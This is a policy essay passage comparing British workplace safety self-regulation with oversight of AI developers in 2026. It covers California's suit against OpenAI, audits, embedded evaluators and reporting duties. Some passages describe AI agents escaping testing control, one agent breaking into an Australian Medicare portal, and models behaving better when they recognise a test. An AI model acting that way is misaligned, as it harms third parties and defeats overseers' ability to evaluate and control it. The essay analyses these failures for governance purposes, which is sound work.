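| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| AI Act (EU), rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
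| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody | None |

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena the same week the company signed the accord. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company's models. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, about four months after the attack on Hugging Face.

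The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a whole community. Both are much older than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had already escaped.

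No court has ruled on these claims. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. HSE would give the first point little weight, because it doesn't treat universal practice as good practice.

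If California wins its suit against OpenAI, the fines may matter less than the orders it also seeks, which would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. According to the complaint, which names two OpenAI entities, the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two entities would owe $400,000 between them. If it instead counted each misled user as a violation, a million users would bring the total to $5 billion.

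The case shows that a voluntary promise can have legal consequences. If a company falsely claims to test its models under strict control, a court may find that it deceived the public. The signatories of the White House accord could face similar claims if they ignore it. But this legal risk gives companies another reason to promise less, and it doesn't affect a company that makes no promises.

It also tests Plumbe's warning. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI itself, and the state is now using it against the company. Other developers may conclude that they should tell officials as little as possible. The attorney general's office says OpenAI had already held some things back and has not answered the office's detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A legal duty to report is the obvious remedy,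 but SB 53's may not cover an incident in which nobody was hurt.

Private groups have also turned to the Unfair Competition Law because SB 53 doesn't let them sue over a developer's failure to comply. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which the campaign group Public Citizen and two others joined, names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. If courts allow such claims, enforcement will depend less on the priorities of one attorney general.

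Carson's point about factory crime applies only in part here. California's head of law enforcement enforces SB 53, so the state has not left AI companies to a more lenient enforcer. But the language used to describe the incidents does make them sound less like offences. In its complaint, the state objects to talk of "rogue" AI because it makes the attack seem like a freak event rather than the foreseeable result of OpenAI's decisions.

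### Supervising a dozen companies

The objection is stronger against an AI developer's purely voluntary promise than it was against a British employer's duty. An employer who ignored an inspector ran at least a small risk of prosecution, whereas a developer that ignores the White House accord faces that risk only if it has also misled people.

Where there is a law, AI developers should be much easier to supervise than British factories were. Plumbe was right that nobody could station an inspector in every works, but only twelve companies had published an AI safety framework by December 2025. A tenth of HSE's frontline inspectors in 2008, or 133 people, would have been enough to give each of those companies eleven full-time inspectors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that a September 2026 order by Governor Gavin Newsom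 contemplates a similar arrangement, with independent verifiers placed inside frontier companies.

Permanent supervision would also weaken the case for leniency. Inspectors who make only rare visits need the firm's goodwill to learn what is going on. On-site inspectors can see much of it themselves, so they could be stricter without losing as much information, provided they understood what they saw.

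A small number of companies can also be harder to confront, because each one matters more to the government. The Los Angeles Times reports that California attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. This gives the state a reason to go easy on both companies. Bonta still sued OpenAI and said his team was "looking very closely" at both (Cheng, 2026, *Rob Bonta*), but his successors may be less willing to confront them.

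The federal government could also stop states from enforcing their laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to discourage state AI regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) describes the order as a threat to SB 53. Gallagher adds that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws but proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks. Congress could end the enforcement of SB 53 with a single statute, whereas British enforcement declined over several years of budget cuts and official reviews.

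American law also lacks the middle of the pyramid. A British inspector can issue a prohibition notice without first going to court. Under SB 53, California can sue for a penalty afterwards. To stop dangerous training, it has to persuade a judge under some other law. OpenAI itself decided to pause its training in August and September 2026. An inspector with the power to order a pause could have imposed one in July and decided when it was safe to resume.

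## Gaps in knowledge and capacity

Self-regulation assumes that companies can recognise their own hazards and that the state can tell when they have not. Where either assumption is false, good intentions and strict laws do not help much, because neither companies nor inspectors can act on a danger they haven't noticed. An inspector who orders a developer to pause training must also decide later whether it is safe to resume, and few governments employ people who could judge that.

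### Firms with no safety organisation

In 1961 the chief inspector of factories, T. W. McCullough, complained that "too many firms still have no safety organisation whatever". He added that existing organisations often did not work, and that many employers seemed to leave their safety problems to the inspectors. Sirrs notes that reported accidents had risen by 15 per cent in three years. Inspectors worried most about accidents to young workers, because these suggested that employers were neglecting to train and supervise newcomers.

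A decade after Robens, McCullough also concluded that employers had to accept more responsibility. But making a firm responsible for hazards doesn't teach it to recognise them. The owner of a small workshop may want to protect the staff and not know that a solvent is poisoning them. A detailed rule at least specifies what to do, whereas goal-setting law leaves the owner to work it out. Robens expected codes of practice and inspectors' advice to provide the missing knowledge, but these could help only owners who read the codes or received a visit.

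Factory inspections were rare. Opening a House of Lords debate on the Robens Report in 1973, Lord Avebury cited the chief inspector's figure of 638 inspectors for 198,000 factories, according to the UK Parliament record. At about 310 factories each, inspectors who visited one every working day and did nothing else would have needed well over a year to visit them all.

Avebury thought these numbers supported self-regulation. Like Plumbe, he doubted that inspectors could police industry thoroughly, and he thought the risk of being caught was too small to be employers' main reason to take care. He was right that inspectors could not do employers' safety work for them, but the shortage of inspectors also meant that they could not tell which employers were taking care.

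### Accidents that employers did not report

The government learned how little it knew about workplace accidents by comparing the reports that employers had to make to the Factory Inspectorate with injured workers' claims for state benefit. In the early 1960s officials noticed that there were more claims than reports. The 1962 survey compared the two, after adjusting for injuries that employers did not have to report.

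In the 1964 survey, factories left 40 per cent of their accidents unreported. Employers reported 268,648 accidents in 1964, so the true total was probably nearer 450,000. Factories with fewer than 100 workers had the worst record, leaving half of their accidents unreported, but they employed only a third of the factory workforce. If accidents were spread evenly across the workforce, larger factories must have left about 35 per cent of theirs unreported. Ignorance of the law in small workshops can therefore explain only part of the underreporting.

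Officials could make this comparison only because employers did not control the benefit records. A worker with a broken arm had a reason to claim benefits whether or not the employer had reported the injury. A government that relies on companies to report their own failures needs a similar independent record to tell whether an industry with few reports is safe or is underreporting.

### Slow disease

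Even benefit claims are an unreliable measure of diseases that take years to develop. Nobody can report the day a worker went deaf from noise, and the worker may have changed employers several times before the damage is obvious.

Of all the hazards, the reformers saw slow disease least clearly. An official at the Ministry of Labour admitted in 1960 that his department called its work "safety, health and welfare" because that order reflected its real priorities. Avebury pointed out that the Robens Report covered the organisation of occupational medicine in "a mere eight pages" and dismissed 1,700 industrial nurses in two sentences. He excused the committee because Parliament was setting up a medical advisory service just as the committee finished its work. The report mentioned mental health only in passing, and a committee member later explained that the subject was probably too difficult.

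The committee generally preferred codes of practice to regulations, but it made an exception for noise. About 600,000 workers faced noise that could damage their hearing, and a code already existed. The committee doubted that the code would work fast enough without legislation behind it, because of "cost and competition factors". This was a large concession, and it is hard to confine to noise, because controlling dust or fumes can also cost a firm money that its rivals don't spend.

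AI safety frameworks have a similar bias towards sudden events. A company can set a threshold for a cyberattack because the attack has a date and a victim. Setting one is harder for a gradual harm that has neither, such as a slow decline in users' ability to work without the product.

### Developers know more than governments

The leading AI developers employ many specialists, own the computers that testing requires, and can study a model for months before any outsider sees it, so McCullough's complaint would not apply to them. In this industry, it is the state that lacks knowledge and depends on the companies for it.

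AI companies have far more resources than government agencies for investigating AI systems. OpenAI said in autumn 2026 that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its own records for cases in which its agents had misbehaved. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the search covered about 50 petabytes of data and used around 7,000 dedicated chips. According to Mint's opinion article *AI oversight*, the equivalent US government agency, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, gets $10 million a year, which is less than OpenAI's search would cost in twenty days.

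Britain has put in more money. According to Mint, Britain's AI Security Institute has an annual budget of about £66 million and is the best-funded agency of its kind in the world. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million (*Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, The Straits Times). The institute tests models before release and looks for ways around their safeguards. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities and with attracting top technical staff, although it pays less than the private sector. Other countries' institutes, including the American one, use its testing software.

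But the institute has no legal power to demand access to a model. In September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. Politico relied on anonymous sources, and British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, the institute did say publicly that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

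By mid-October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said of the arrangement's security, "When you're reliant on someone else's technology, you have to be clear-eyed" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

The episode suggests that access matters more than money. The American agency has a far smaller budget than the British one, but the US government could apparently decide who else saw the models just by asking. Even Britain's first factory inspectors had a right of entry that the AI Security Institute lacks.

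Without the developers' cooperation, the AI Security Institute could still examine open-weight models, which anyone can download. It has found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Testing open-weight models would therefore give Britain a rough idea of what closed models could do, several months late, but it would not reveal a fault specific to one company's closed model.

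### What nobody can yet measure

Frontier developers know more about their models than outsiders do, but they may still know too little to judge the hazards, since the science of measuring AI models is immature. Defenders of self-regulation could reply that developers' greater knowledge is the best reason to let them judge their own models. This argument is stronger for frontier developers than it was for a workshop with no safety officer.

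Some tests have become too easy. If one model completes 97 tasks out of 100 and its successor completes 99, the successor may be slightly or vastly more capable, and the score can't show which. Evaluators, including METR, say their longest tasks no longer measure the strongest models reliably. Harder tasks would help for a while, but a task that would take a skilled person a month is expensive to write and check.

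Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 5 per cent of real jobs but recognises four out of five tests and behaves perfectly in those. Evaluators would record misbehaviour in only 1 per cent of tests. A developer with a limit of 2 per cent would release the model in good faith, and a government using the same tests would agree. Factory managers could also tidy up for an inspector, but the inspector could talk to the workers or come back unannounced.

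Rare failures are hard to catch in testing because evaluators see far fewer runs than occur in actual use. OpenAI's search of its records covered billions of runs, and the company has told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. If an agent broke into an outside system once in every 10 million runs, a billion runs would produce about 100 break-ins, but an evaluator who carried out 10,000 runs would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing even one. Evaluators can improve those odds by concentrating on situations that seem likely to go wrong, but these can be hard to guess. One of OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into a government website while researching medical spending.

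### The Medicare portal

That break-in took place in Australia in June 2026. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and made the server carry out its instructions. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file.

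The immediate harm was slight. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) cites the defence minister as saying that the portal held aggregated statistics, not patients' records. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

The delay in reporting was more serious. The dates come from emails and messages that the government released to parliament, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026):

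| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal | 88 |
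| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office | 92 |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice a breach by its own agent, which it discovered by searching old records. Even well-equipped companies can therefore fail to recognise a hazard, especially when they run more agents than people can watch.

OpenAI then waited at least 29 days before telling anyone in Australia. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that this was a mistake and that it is better to warn with partial information. OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where it went unread for almost 36 hours.

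The government's own defences also failed. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. In 2024 auditors found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024). The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) records that Services Australia agreed to ten recommendations, but the agency evidently still had work to do two years later.

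In the 1960s, British officials could check employers' reports against benefit claims. The nearest equivalent for an AI intrusion is the victim's own computer logs, which are useful only if the victim monitors them. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had looked for similar incidents involving Australian government systems and found none. That may well be true, but Australia has no independent record to check this against.

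### Duties to report

Going only by the companies' own evidence, OpenAI broke no specific Australian duty by waiting to notify. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

Laws in force elsewhere would probably not have covered the breach. Nobody was hurt, so it would not meet SB 53's definition of a critical incident unless, for example, the agent had deceived OpenAI. Even then, OpenAI would have had to tell California, not Australia. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But it defines these largely by the harm they cause, and an agent that read some program files on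 a statistics server probably did too little harm to qualify.

British law in the 1960s had the same weakness, since it required reports mainly of actual injuries. A near miss can reveal as much about a hazard as an accident does, and when a risk could become catastrophic, it is much better to learn about it from a near miss.

If Australia had had a 15-day rule like California's that covered the breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. A 24-hour rule would have brought the report forward by about four weeks. Neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident, because a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. A duty to report therefore needs to be paired with a duty to monitor agents while they run, or to review the records within a fixed time, because otherwise the law gives developers an incentive not to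 look for incidents.

The Australian government plans to introduce legislation in 2027 to create an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could penalise companies that fail to notify the government quickly or refuse independent checks of their models. Officials are also considering making it a crime for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. The offence would resemble Britain's general duties, but it would apply only after harm had occurred.

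### Public expertise, outside testing or delay?

A lack of public expertise is the easiest part of the problem to fix. With only about a dozen companies to supervise, a government needs a few hundred very good inspectors, and Britain has shown it can recruit such people on civil service pay. Some of them should work on detection. The Tribune reports that two British government pilots used frontier AI to find and deal with more than a thousand weaknesses in public systems, and that the time to fix known weaknesses had fallen from 50 days to eight. Kwon also advised Australian organisations to protect their websites better. This is sensible, because criminals will use agents too, but it means that the people exposed to the risk have to pay to control it.

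Expertise is of limited use without a right of access to models. Australia's proposed penalties would create that right in law, but a smaller country may find it difficult to enforce, since a developer could withhold its products or the developer's home government could object. Developers would find it harder to refuse countries that tested models jointly.

Private firms could add testing capacity faster than the civil service can, and could pay higher salaries. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Britain's institute to help a private testing industry grow by maintaining shared testing software and helping to set the requirements that firms must meet for official certification. They admit this would go beyond the institute's present remit. A tester that depends on developers for fees and access has reason not to upset them, so a public body would still have to check the quality of the work.

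The Australian Computer Society, which publishes Information Age and represents technology workers, asked about the government's plan, "Where are those people?" The society has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because several governments and a new private industry would be hiring from the same small group of specialists, many of whom already work for the developers.

Neither public nor private testers can assess a model's abilities without adequate tests. If existing tests can't show whether a model is safe to run with access to the internet, a second team using the same tests won't be able to show it either. This is the best case for delay, but it applies only to abilities that could do great harm and that evaluators can't yet assess. A developer could still release a model for ordinary office work while keeping it off outside networks.

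Even this limited form of delay deprives users of benefits and may put a careful company at a disadvantage against a careless one. It also achieves nothing unless someone uses the time to improve the tests. If governments lack the expertise to decide when the tests are good enough to end the delay, the developers will decide instead.

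## Who speaks for the people exposed to the risk

A developer that decides for itself when a model is safe enough takes a risk with other people's lives, and those people may have nobody to speak for them. British workers gained union safety representatives to speak for them, though Robens had not recommended this. Critics say that self-regulation stops working when these representatives become too weak to press an employer. The same criticism applies to AI unless someone similarly independent speaks for the public.

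### From consultation to representation

Robens called worker involvement "quite central" to his inquiry, but he thought compulsory safety representatives and committees would be "rather too rigid". According to Ashton, the Robens committee instead proposed a general duty on employers to consult their workers and a code of practice with model arrangements. Employers would largely have decided whom to consult and how.

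The unions wanted to choose the safety representatives themselves, and they won that right in the Safety Representatives and Safety Committees Regulations 1977, which took effect in October 1978. *The role and effectiveness of safety representatives* (Walters, Nichols and colleagues, 2005), a Cardiff University study for HSE, traces the regulations to a long union campaign whose arguments conflicted with Robens's.

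A union that the employer recognises for bargaining may appoint safety representatives from among the employees. The employer can't withdraw the appointment, and must give representatives paid time off for their duties and training. They may inspect the workplace every three months, or sooner after a serious accident or a major change, and may talk privately with workers. If two of them ask for a safety committee, the employer has three months to set one up. The employer may withhold information if disclosing it would seriously damage the business, unless the damage would come from what the information reveals about safety.

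The regulations don't let representatives stop work. A representative who finds an unguarded machine can complain to the employer and then to an inspector, so the representative's influence depends on whether the union or the inspector will press the employer.

### Committees without unions

The weakening of unions that worries Tombs and Whyte was not immediate. A year after the regulations took effect, 79 per cent of the employees in an HSE survey worked somewhere with a safety representative. By 2005, according to Walters and colleagues, only about 7 million of Britain's 21 million workers belonged to a union.

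In 1990 unions chose the workers' members on about four-fifths of joint safety committees, but by 1998 they did so on only a third. This loss of union control is easy to miss in the figures for formal arrangements, because the share of surveyed workplaces with a safety committee or representative of some kind was 66 per cent in 1980 and 68 per cent in 1998.

Since 1996 employers have also had to consult workers who have no union representative. HSE's *Both regulations* explains that employers may do this directly or through elected representatives. Walters and colleagues consider this a poor substitute, partly because an employer who prefers to consult directly does not have to hold an election.

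National tripartism changed in a similar way. Unions kept their seats on the Health and Safety Commission, which gave them a voice in policy but little power to insist on what they wanted. In 2004, the Commission's union and employer members issued a joint declaration that called for representatives to work "in partnership with management". Walters and colleagues suggest that unions accepted such language partly to slow their loss of influence.

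Inspectors did little to help. HSE told them in 1978 not to consider enforcing the regulations until every voluntary means of settling a dispute had failed. Bryson, who reviewed the regulations on their thirtieth anniversary, complained that many employers still ignored their duty to consult without being penalized.

### Did unions halve the injury rate?

British officials often claimed that workplaces with union safety representatives and joint committees had less than half the injuries of those without consultation. They relied on a 1995 study by Reilly and colleagues, which used a 1990 survey of workplaces. The study estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees in private factories where managers handled safety alone, and 5.7 fewer per 1,000 where unions chose all the worker members of a safety committee.

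Even if the results are accurate, most of the apparent benefit came from having a committee, and the rest from unions choosing its members. Factories where unions had chosen none of the committee's members still had an estimated 4.9 fewer injuries.

Walters and colleagues tried to reproduce the original results and could not. The data covered 436 workplaces and more than 40 variables, so some groups were very small. Two types of committee in the original study had only 13 workplaces each, and one industry had four. With groups that small, slight differences in how researchers sort the workplaces can change the results. In the repeat analysis, the estimated injury rate under managers alone fell from 10.6 to 5.1, and the effect of committees chosen entirely by unions was no longer statistically significant.

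They then tried simpler models, which grouped all forms of joint arrangement together. The surveys defined injuries differently, so the rates in this table are comparable only within a row.

| Analysis | Injuries per 1,000, managers alone | Injuries per 1,000, joint arrangements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 survey (unions choose all workers' members) | 10.6 | 4.9 | −54% |
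| Simplified model, 1990 survey | 3.4 | 2.9 | −15% |
| Simplified model, 1998 survey | 16.3 | 15.6 | −4%, not significant |
| 1998 survey, corrected for two-way causation | 36 | 26 | −28% |

The correction in the last row matters because workers in dangerous factories have a reason to join a union. Without the correction, a union can look responsible for injuries that preceded it. Another analysis of the 1998 survey, by Fenn and Ashby, found more reported injuries where workers had representation. Representatives may have made employers report accidents they would otherwise have hidden.

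Walters and colleagues conclude only that employers should not leave safety to managers alone. One of those colleagues, Theo Nichols, had co-written *Safety or Profit* three decades earlier and had no obvious reason to want to discredit a statistic that unions favour.

### Ten workplaces

The Cardiff team also studied five chemical plants and five construction sites. All five plants recognised unions. The two with the best-developed representation had better accident records than the industry average, and their workers thought more highly of how managers handled safety. At one of the worst plants, managers had given the safety representative no training or facilities. Managers there and at another weak performer also tended to blame injuries on the attitudes of the injured, much as critics accuse Robens of doing.

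Three of the construction sites had no union. Managers at these sites said they consulted workers, but many managers took this to mean telling workers the rules. Workers said they would not become union representatives for fear that present and future employers would punish them. On one unionised site, where a union official worked full-time on safety, nearly half the manual workers surveyed named him as the person most likely to solve a safety problem.

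Walters and colleagues conclude that worker representation works only if strong law and outside inspection support it. It also needs committed senior managers who can assess hazards competently, and representatives who are independent of management, have a union's support and stay in touch with the workers they speak for. Most of the ten workplaces they studied did not meet all these conditions, even though the researchers had probably picked better workplaces than average.

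Ten cases aren't enough to separate the effect of representation from that of good management, since a well-run plant is likely to have both fewer accidents and a more active safety representative. The researchers doubted that the successful representatives could have done much without their managers' support. If so, representation works best where the employer already wants it and workers need it least. Strong law and outside inspection matter because they could make representation work where the employer doesn't want it.

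### Candidates for the role in AI

Three groups might do for the public what safety representatives do for workers.

| Group | Who appoints and pays them | What they may see | Can they stop anything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British safety representatives | A union appoints them and the employer must pay them | The workplace, accident sites and safety documents | No |
| AI developers' employees | The developer, often partly in shares | Whatever their jobs require | Not formally, but they can object or resign |
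| Private auditors | Usually the developer | Confidential information, to a depth set by the contract | No |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer chooses them, and pays some of them | Nearly as much as staff at Anthropic, apparently less at OpenAI | No |

### Employees

AI staff know their workplace as well as any safety representative did. Their skills are scarce, so a company has reason to listen to them, whereas few British factory workers could have influenced their employer by resigning. AI staff have also spoken out together, in the open letter of June 2024 and in another, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July 2026. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of advanced models after researchers had left his company and voiced fears about the technology.

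But staff who own shares have much the same financial interest as the company. In the earlier invented example, a company worth $500 billion gained $10 billion by launching early and took a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. An employee with $5 million in its shares would gain $100,000 and face an expected loss of $50,000, so the launch would be as good a bet for the employee as for the company. Many employees would give more weight to the danger to others, but they would be acting against their own financial interest, whereas a safety representative who asked for a machine guard was protecting their own hands as well as their colleagues'.

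Employees who raise concerns also risk their jobs. CNBC reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whichever account is right, employees who can't tell what the company permits will probably say less to outsiders.

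California's SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law doesn't list outside evaluators as permitted recipients, so an employee who confides in one would need some other legal protection. A British safety representative may speak to inspectors as part of the role, and can complain to an employment tribunal if the employer punishes them for doing it.

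### Private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes that private auditors with access to confidential information check developers' safety claims. Some of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already do similar work and could expect more of it, although the paper notes that co-authorship does not imply endorsement by their employers.

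The proposal has four levels of assurance. At the first, which the paper describes as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential material and examine the whole company. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the paper says neither the third nor the fourth is feasible yet. Today, an auditor can therefore find faults in what a developer discloses but can't guarantee that the developer has disclosed everything.

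A developer that chooses and pays its auditor can hire a more lenient one next time. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms to prevent this, along with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to supervise the auditors and an urgent search for other ways to pay them. Boards and executives would receive the full reports, while the public might get a shortened or redacted version.

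Illinois and California have both legislated on AI audits. A legal requirement can stop a developer from cancelling audits, but it does less to protect an auditor who criticizes the developer if the developer still chooses who gets the next contract.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so they could check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made the same promise.

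Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive this access and would publish its findings. The team's six members get company hardware, workspace and nearly the same use of internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to 春夏冬 (2026) in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, a Japanese news report whose headline adds that Anthropic has no veto over publication of the risk analysis.

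OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce on 16 November, the day California sued it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, and he points out that the company did not mention Altman's pledge.

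Before either company had announced its arrangements, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was not one, because it had too few staff and too little independence, and Anthropic could revoke any authority it had. As evidence that METR lacked independence, he cited its admission that some of its people have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

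The complaint about staff is weaker now, since six people watching one company is far closer supervision than any British factory had. METR is also free to publish, and if it reported that Anthropic had broken its own safety framework, California's attorney general could use the report to bring a case under SB 53. Gyges is still right about authority. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have government backing, while METR can stay only as long as Anthropic lets it.

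Money also threatens the evaluators' independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not own its shares, a standard that would disqualify many of its own employees. Yet Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly fund another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, but it could still lose business if it offends Anthropic. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they evaluate.

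Anthropic is also discussing trials in which non-profit groups would use their own funds. This would remove one source of influence, but the company would still control access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the balance of power between evaluators and developers as lopsided, because no common rules govern how they work together.

### Experts and representatives

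METR may be competent and brave without representing anyone. Workplace safety representatives answer to the union that appointed them and learn what worries their colleagues by working beside them. People outside an AI company can read what its evaluators publish, but they can't instruct or replace the evaluators, or ask them to look into something. The evaluators can tell the public how large a risk is, but they have no mandate to accept it on the public's behalf.

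The 2026 arrangements left the public out at the national level too, because the White House accord had no equivalent of the unions' seats on the British commission.

The Robens committee admired the Swedish construction industry's safety foundation, which, as Ashton describes it, paid for its technical and medical services through a levy on employers. A similar arrangement could help with both problems. A levy on AI developers could fund a public body that appointed the evaluators, so that no developer could choose its own or cut off their pay. Its board could include employees and people from outside the industry.

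Choosing outsiders for a board to represent the people at risk would be hard. Factory workers can elect a representative, but an AI catastrophe could harm people in every country, most of whom have no vote where the developers are based. Even with an imperfect board, though, the company that creates the risk would no longer decide who may examine it, as it does now.

### Harm beyond the factory fence

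Defenders of the present arrangement could reply that the public doesn't need safety representatives because politicians already take harm to the public more seriously than harm to workers. Tombs and Whyte, who are critics of self-regulation, provide evidence for this. They link the growing attention to work-related deaths, and the Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007, to transport disasters whose victims were members of the public. Risks that crossed what they call the "factory fence" threatened middle-class commuters as well as workers.

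The response to the AI incidents of 2026 fits this pattern. California sued OpenAI and Australia began planning a new regulator, although the incidents apparently injured nobody. The Robens committee wanted prosecution kept as a last resort even though about 1,000 people a year were dying at work. The public therefore probably has more political influence over AI developers than British workers had over their employers, which weakens the objection.

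Strong public feeling doesn't always produce strong law, though. Tombs and Whyte note that the 2007 Act excluded personal liability for directors and the government expected no more than 10 to 13 successful prosecutions a year.

Political attention also tends to follow a disaster, whoever the victims are. Offshore oil workers gained the right to elect safety representatives only after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, although unions, government and the industry had argued for years over how safety law should apply offshore. A safety representative can object to a machine before it hurts anyone. The public needs someone who can do the same with an AI model, because the worst accidents developers describe might leave few survivors to demand a better law.

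## Evidence that self-regulation reduces harm, or fails to

Far fewer people die at work in Britain now than in 1974, but much of the fall would probably have happened without the 1974 Act. Defenders of the Robens system cite the fall as evidence that the system keeps people alive, even though it prosecutes few employers and gives workers little say. HVP Magazine's *Fatality figures at record low after 40 years* (2014) reported that HSE saw the long fall in injuries as showing the Act's impact.

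### British deaths since 1974

| Year | Deaths from accidents at work | People counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 651 | Employees |
| 1977 | 524 | Employees |
| 1980 | 440 | Employees |
| 1981 | 495 | All workers |
| 1985 | 471 | All workers |
| 1988/89 | 609 | All workers |
| 2005/06 | 217 | All workers |
| 2024/25 | 128 | All workers |
| 2025/26 | 126 (provisional) | All workers |

The first two figures come from a written answer in Hansard (1979). Those from 1980 to 1988/89 come from Statista's *Number of fatal injuries to workers in Great Britain* (2023), which reproduces the official series, and the most recent comes from HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). The count began to include the self-employed in 1981, so the apparent rise that year doesn't show that work became more dangerous. The Piper Alpha fire caused most of the jump in 1988/89.

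HSE warns that chance affects the yearly count. With about 126 deaths, chance alone would often move the total by 11 or so in either direction. The drop from 128 to 126 is therefore not evidence of improvement, though the fall since 1974 is far too large to be chance.

### How much of the fall is due to the Act?

Alan Spence, a former chief statistician at HSE, calculated in *What difference did Robens make?* (2022) that the rate of fatal injuries fell by 88 per cent between 1974 and 2019/20, or 4.8 per cent a year. But deaths had already been falling by 3.5 per cent a year between 1961 and 1970.

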